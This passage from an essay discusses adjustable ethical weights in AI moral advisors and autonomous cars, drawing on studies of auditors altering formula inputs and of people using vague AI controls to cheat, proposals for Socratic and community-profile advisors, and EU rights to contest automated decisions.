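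In a more realistic version, the car has only a probability for each death, and the knob gives the passenger's life a weight between 0 and 1 and the other person's life the remainder. At 0.6, passengers count their own lives 1.5 times as much as a stranger's. Suppose that swerving has a 50 percent chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 90 percent chance of killing a pedestrian. The car compares 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and swerves, because 0.30 is the smaller expected loss. If the knob were set above about 0.64, the car would go straight.

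This weight has a clearer meaning than a weight on honesty, because both sides of the comparison are probabilities of a death, so a legislature or court could set a limit on it. In one of Contissa and colleagues' examples, a passenger values their own life 99 times as much as a stranger's. The car goes straight, which is certain to kill someone else, because swerving would carry a 2 percent risk of death for the passenger. Contissa and colleagues question whether the necessity defense should still apply, and want regulation or case law to decide how much selfishness is acceptable. They also argue that a manufacturer should be liable if its knob allows an illegal choice, and that selfish settings should cost more to insure.

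Passengers are therefore answerable for how they set the knob. The family of a pedestrian hit by the car can't change the setting, but they may be able to sue the passenger who chose it. Someone hurt by a lie that an AI approved will rarely have a comparable remedy.

Gogoll and Müller, as summarized by Contissa and colleagues, argue that every car should have the same mandatory setting. They say that personal settings would produce results society doesn't want, and that minimizing everyone's risk is in people's considered interest. The problem is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone ends up worse off when each person makes the choice that is best for them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a selfish setting lowers its owner's yearly risk of death by one in a million, while everyone else's selfish settings raise it by three in a million. Each person is safer choosing the selfish setting,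 whatever the others do. But if everyone chooses it, each person's risk is two in a million higher than if nobody had.

Honesty may work in a similar way, since people can gain from their own convenient lies but lose when they can't believe their friends.

A mandatory impartial setting could also do harm if it led many people to refuse automated cars, because they would lose the safety benefits. In surveys from 2015 that Contissa and colleagues cite, people approved of cars that minimize deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers, and most seemed to oppose a law requiring cars to minimize deaths. However, the surveys asked about cars that nobody could buy yet.

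A mandatory setting is easier to contest in one respect. Pedestrians can campaign against a single public rule that a body is responsible for, but they can't challenge the private settings of every passing car.

Other proposals reject the choice between personal and mandatory settings. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* opposes both, while *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) defends a combination of the two. Lawmakers haven't settled the matter either. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) describes the "(non-)regulation" of these dilemmas in Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving.

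### Adjusting until the system agrees

Someone who has already decided to tell the lie can lower the weight on honesty until the verdict favors it. The tool then only helps them justify their decision. This could be worse than having no tool, because they can now tell the friend, or themselves, that a neutral system approved.

Accountants have studied a similar habit among auditors, who sometimes use a formula to decide how many of a client's records to check, based on inputs such as their assessment of risk. *Factors Influencing Working Backwards Among Auditors* (Farewell, 2001) describes a study in which experienced auditors worked through a case using software that recorded their steps. About 30 percent "worked backwards", changing their inputs to alter the number of records the formula gave. This happened about as often with their own firm's formula as with an unfamiliar one.

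The formula should require fewer records when auditors have tested more of the client's internal controls. Working backwards removed that relationship, so the final number no longer reflected the evidence.

At the accounting firm Grant Thornton, auditors whose sample size differed from the formula's by ten or more had to write a memo justifying the difference. They could avoid the memo by changing the inputs so that the formula gave the number they wanted. A slider for value weights similarly lets users get the verdict they want without explaining why it is right.

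*An Experimental Assessment of Recent Professional Developments in Nonstatistical Audit Sampling Guidance* (Messier, Kachelmeier and Jensen, 2001) likewise found that auditors worked backwards with a newly revised formula. The study involved 149 experienced auditors, but Farewell considers its evidence indirect because it compared the sample sizes one group chose by intuition with those computed from another group's inputs.

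These studies are 25 years old, and choosing a sample size is very different from judging a lie. The auditors may also have been right to distrust the formula. They were trying to reach an answer that seemed sensible to them, which isn't the same as looking for an excuse. Still, the results show that trained professionals will alter a formula's inputs when they don't like its output, even when their firm has adopted the formula to keep judgments consistent.

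*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides newer evidence about dials and self-interest. People rolled a die ten times in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. Some of the 597 participants in the first experiment reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report them and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

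| How people gave their reports or instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to use the machine, gave very similar results among those who used it. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that a vague instruction lets people benefit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat. To cheat with explicit rules, someone had to write that a roll of one should become, say, a six, whereas someone using the dial only had to set it closer to profit.

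Lowering a weight on honesty is vague in the same way, and it may be easier than writing "I may deceive my friends when the truth is awkward". But the participants wanted money, and they used the dial to get a machine to act rather than to get its approval. The study therefore supports the worry about vague controls more than the claim that people use moral advice to excuse themselves.

### What happens when the weights carry over

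Defenders of adjustable weights can reply that a user who lowers the weight on honesty to excuse one lie has to accept the verdicts that the new weight produces in other cases. Suppose the user saves the setting of 0.5 and later asks about a lie by their brother, who hid their mother's fall from the user for a month so that the user could study for an exam in peace. The user is angry and expects the system to judge the lie wrong. The table gives invented contributions for both lies.

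| | The user's lie to the friend | The brother's lie to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | -0.72 | -0.90 |
| Well-being of the person deceived | +0.72 | +0.72 |
| Trust | -0.30 | -0.20 |
| Total with all weights at 1 | -0.30 | -0.38 |
| Total with honesty at 0.5 | +0.06 | +0.07 |

The setting that makes the user's lie acceptable also makes the brother's acceptable. If the user changes only the weight on honesty, they can approve their own lie and condemn the brother's only by setting it between about 0.578 and 0.583. Nobody could plausibly claim to value honesty that precisely, so the user has to look for a real difference between the lies or change their mind about one of them.

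The two cases may well differ, since the brother's lie deprived the user of a chance to visit their mother, while the friend may have lost nothing similar. If so, the system should add that consideration or change the scores, and it can leave the weight on honesty unchanged. A clash between two verdicts is therefore a good reason to think again, but it doesn't prove that the user was making excuses. Kagan's argument also applies here, since honesty might matter more in one setting than in another.

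A determined user can get around the check by using more sliders. With trust at 0 and honesty at 0.9, the total is +0.07 for the user's lie and -0.09 for the brother's. A third case might expose the problem, because trust would also have no weight when somebody passes on the user's secrets. With eight sliders, it could take many cases to expose it. The check also fails if the user sets new weights for every question.

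Before saving a new weight, software could make evasion harder by showing users a few other verdicts that the weight would reverse. Ideally it would ask users to judge those cases first, so that they couldn't adjust their opinions to fit the setting. Even then, someone who consistently cares little about honesty would pass the check.

### An advisor that starts from the user's principles

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, defend an AI system that gives moral advice based on the user's own values. They think people often fall short of their own standards because they lack time or information, or because emotion distorts their judgment. Someone who cares about animals, for example, may not know which restaurants buy meat from humane farms. The system would ask about the user's principles, gather the facts and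 rank the options by how well they meet those principles.

The "ideal observer" comes from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who analyzed moral statements in terms of how an observer with full knowledge, no personal interest and consistent judgment would react. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor is similarly consistent and dispassionate, but it applies the user's values instead of reacting from a single standpoint.

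They expect the advisor to give some surprising answers and see this as a strength. If a user chooses utilitarian principles, which aim at the greatest overall benefit, the advisor might recommend giving most of their income to charity. The user could then decide to give more than before, or conclude that utilitarianism demands too much and adopt a milder principle. This back-and-forth aims at what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, where a person's principles and judgments about cases fit together.

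Changing a principle because its verdict seems wrong isn't always cheating, though from the outside it can look like an auditor working backwards from the result they want. The difference is whether the person also considers changing the judgment and then sticks to the revised principle in other cases, including inconvenient ones.

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) doubt that an advisor of this kind would lead people to question their values. People tend to think their own values are better than other people's, so they may trust advice based on those values without examining it. They may also feel that they did their moral work when they set up the advisor. If its advice surprises them, they can follow or reject it without understanding why their values led to it.

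The critics prefer Lara and Deckers's idea of a "Socratic" advisor, which would supply facts, point out unclear concepts and inconsistencies, and ask questions without starting from a fixed set of values. For the lie, it might ask why the user's reason for deceiving the friend wouldn't also excuse the brother.

Neither side tests its prediction on users. The critics also set a demanding standard. They want advice to improve people's moral motivation, but a user could contest a verdict without becoming a better person. The auditor studies suggest that some people will change the inputs when they dislike the output, but most of Farewell's auditors didn't. A Socratic advisor seems the better safeguard against excuses because it makes users give reasons, although it doesn't require the developer to give any.

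That gap also matters for the "moral filters" that Giubilini and Savulescu propose to stop people from using the advisor for evil ends. The filters would rule out certain advice, such as advice to kill or steal, and a pool of moral experts would help choose them. Users can't remove a filter by changing their own principles. Someone who thinks a filter is wrong, perhaps because they believe stealing food to save a starving person is justified, needs the experts or the developer to respond.

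### Settings that a group can share

In *Infrastructuring Contestability* (2025), the independent researcher Andreas Mayer proposes that each community work together to write and maintain a profile of its values that software can read. The profile could include rights and duties as well as preferences. Users would choose which profiles apply in each situation, for example one for scientific discussion and another for a family chat. All profiles would have to respect shared rules based on human rights, law and widely accepted ethical norms.

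Members who disagree with a profile could "fork" it by leaving to start a new community with different values. Mayer counts this as a powerful form of contestation. But forking has the same weakness as a personal slider, since those who leave get their own settings and the original profile stays the same. The discussion before a split is more promising, because members who want to change the profile have to persuade others. The proposal would come much closer to contestability if communities also had to answer objections from members and outsiders.

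In Mayer's policing example, a police department would have to publish its priorities as numbers, such as 10 for violent crime and 1 for minor infractions. The department could then test whether software follows those priorities before buying it. Residents couldn't change the weights themselves, but they could ask the department why it chose them. For a decision that affects a whole city, that seems more useful than letting each person adjust the weights privately.

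No user study supports the proposal, and Mayer acknowledges serious risks. Communities could become isolated, large groups could dominate small ones, and people might find it tiring to manage several profiles.

The Moral Parliament tool is a working website for dividing money among charitable projects. Its delegates represent different worldviews, each with its own numerical weights. A utilitarian delegate might give shrimp a high moral weight, while another gives them none. The tool scores every project from each worldview, then combines the scores by a method the user selects.

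The choice of method can decide the result. Suppose six delegates score a shrimp project at 0 and a malaria project at 6, while four others score them at 20 and 5.

- Averaging the scores over all ten delegates gives the shrimp project 8.0 and the malaria project 5.6, so shrimp win.
- In ranked-choice voting, malaria wins by six votes to four.
- Under maximin, which picks the project whose lowest score is highest, malaria wins by 5 to 0.

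Unlike value sliders, the tool therefore lets users change the aggregation rule. It also shows them when a result depends on that rule more than on anybody's values. But a user who wants the shrimp project to win can try one rule after another until it does. Nobody else is there to object, because the delegates are only sets of numbers that the user controls. A group could use the tool to argue about real spending if its members shared their settings and had to defend them to one another.

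### When the law obliges someone to answer

European law gives people some rights to have a challenge answered, but mainly when an organization decides something about them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. When an organization makes such a decision because a contract requires it or because the person explicitly consented, Article 22(3) gives that person the right to human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. These rights have applied since May 25, 2018.

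In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An employer who relied heavily on an AI's moral verdict about a worker might therefore come under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act offers less but can also apply when a human makes the final decision. It gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The organization must have based the decision on output from a high-risk AI system, and the right covers most of the areas listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring or access to essential services. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An explanation may help them prepare a challenge, but Article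 86 doesn't entitle them to a new decision.

Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 for the areas in Annex III. The postponed provisions include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so it is unclear how much people can use Article 86 before then.

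Ordinary chatbot advice mostly falls outside both articles. When a user asks whether to lie to a friend, no organization decides anything about the user, who is free to ignore the answer. The friend can't use these rights against the chatbot's developer either, because the user makes the decision that affects her.
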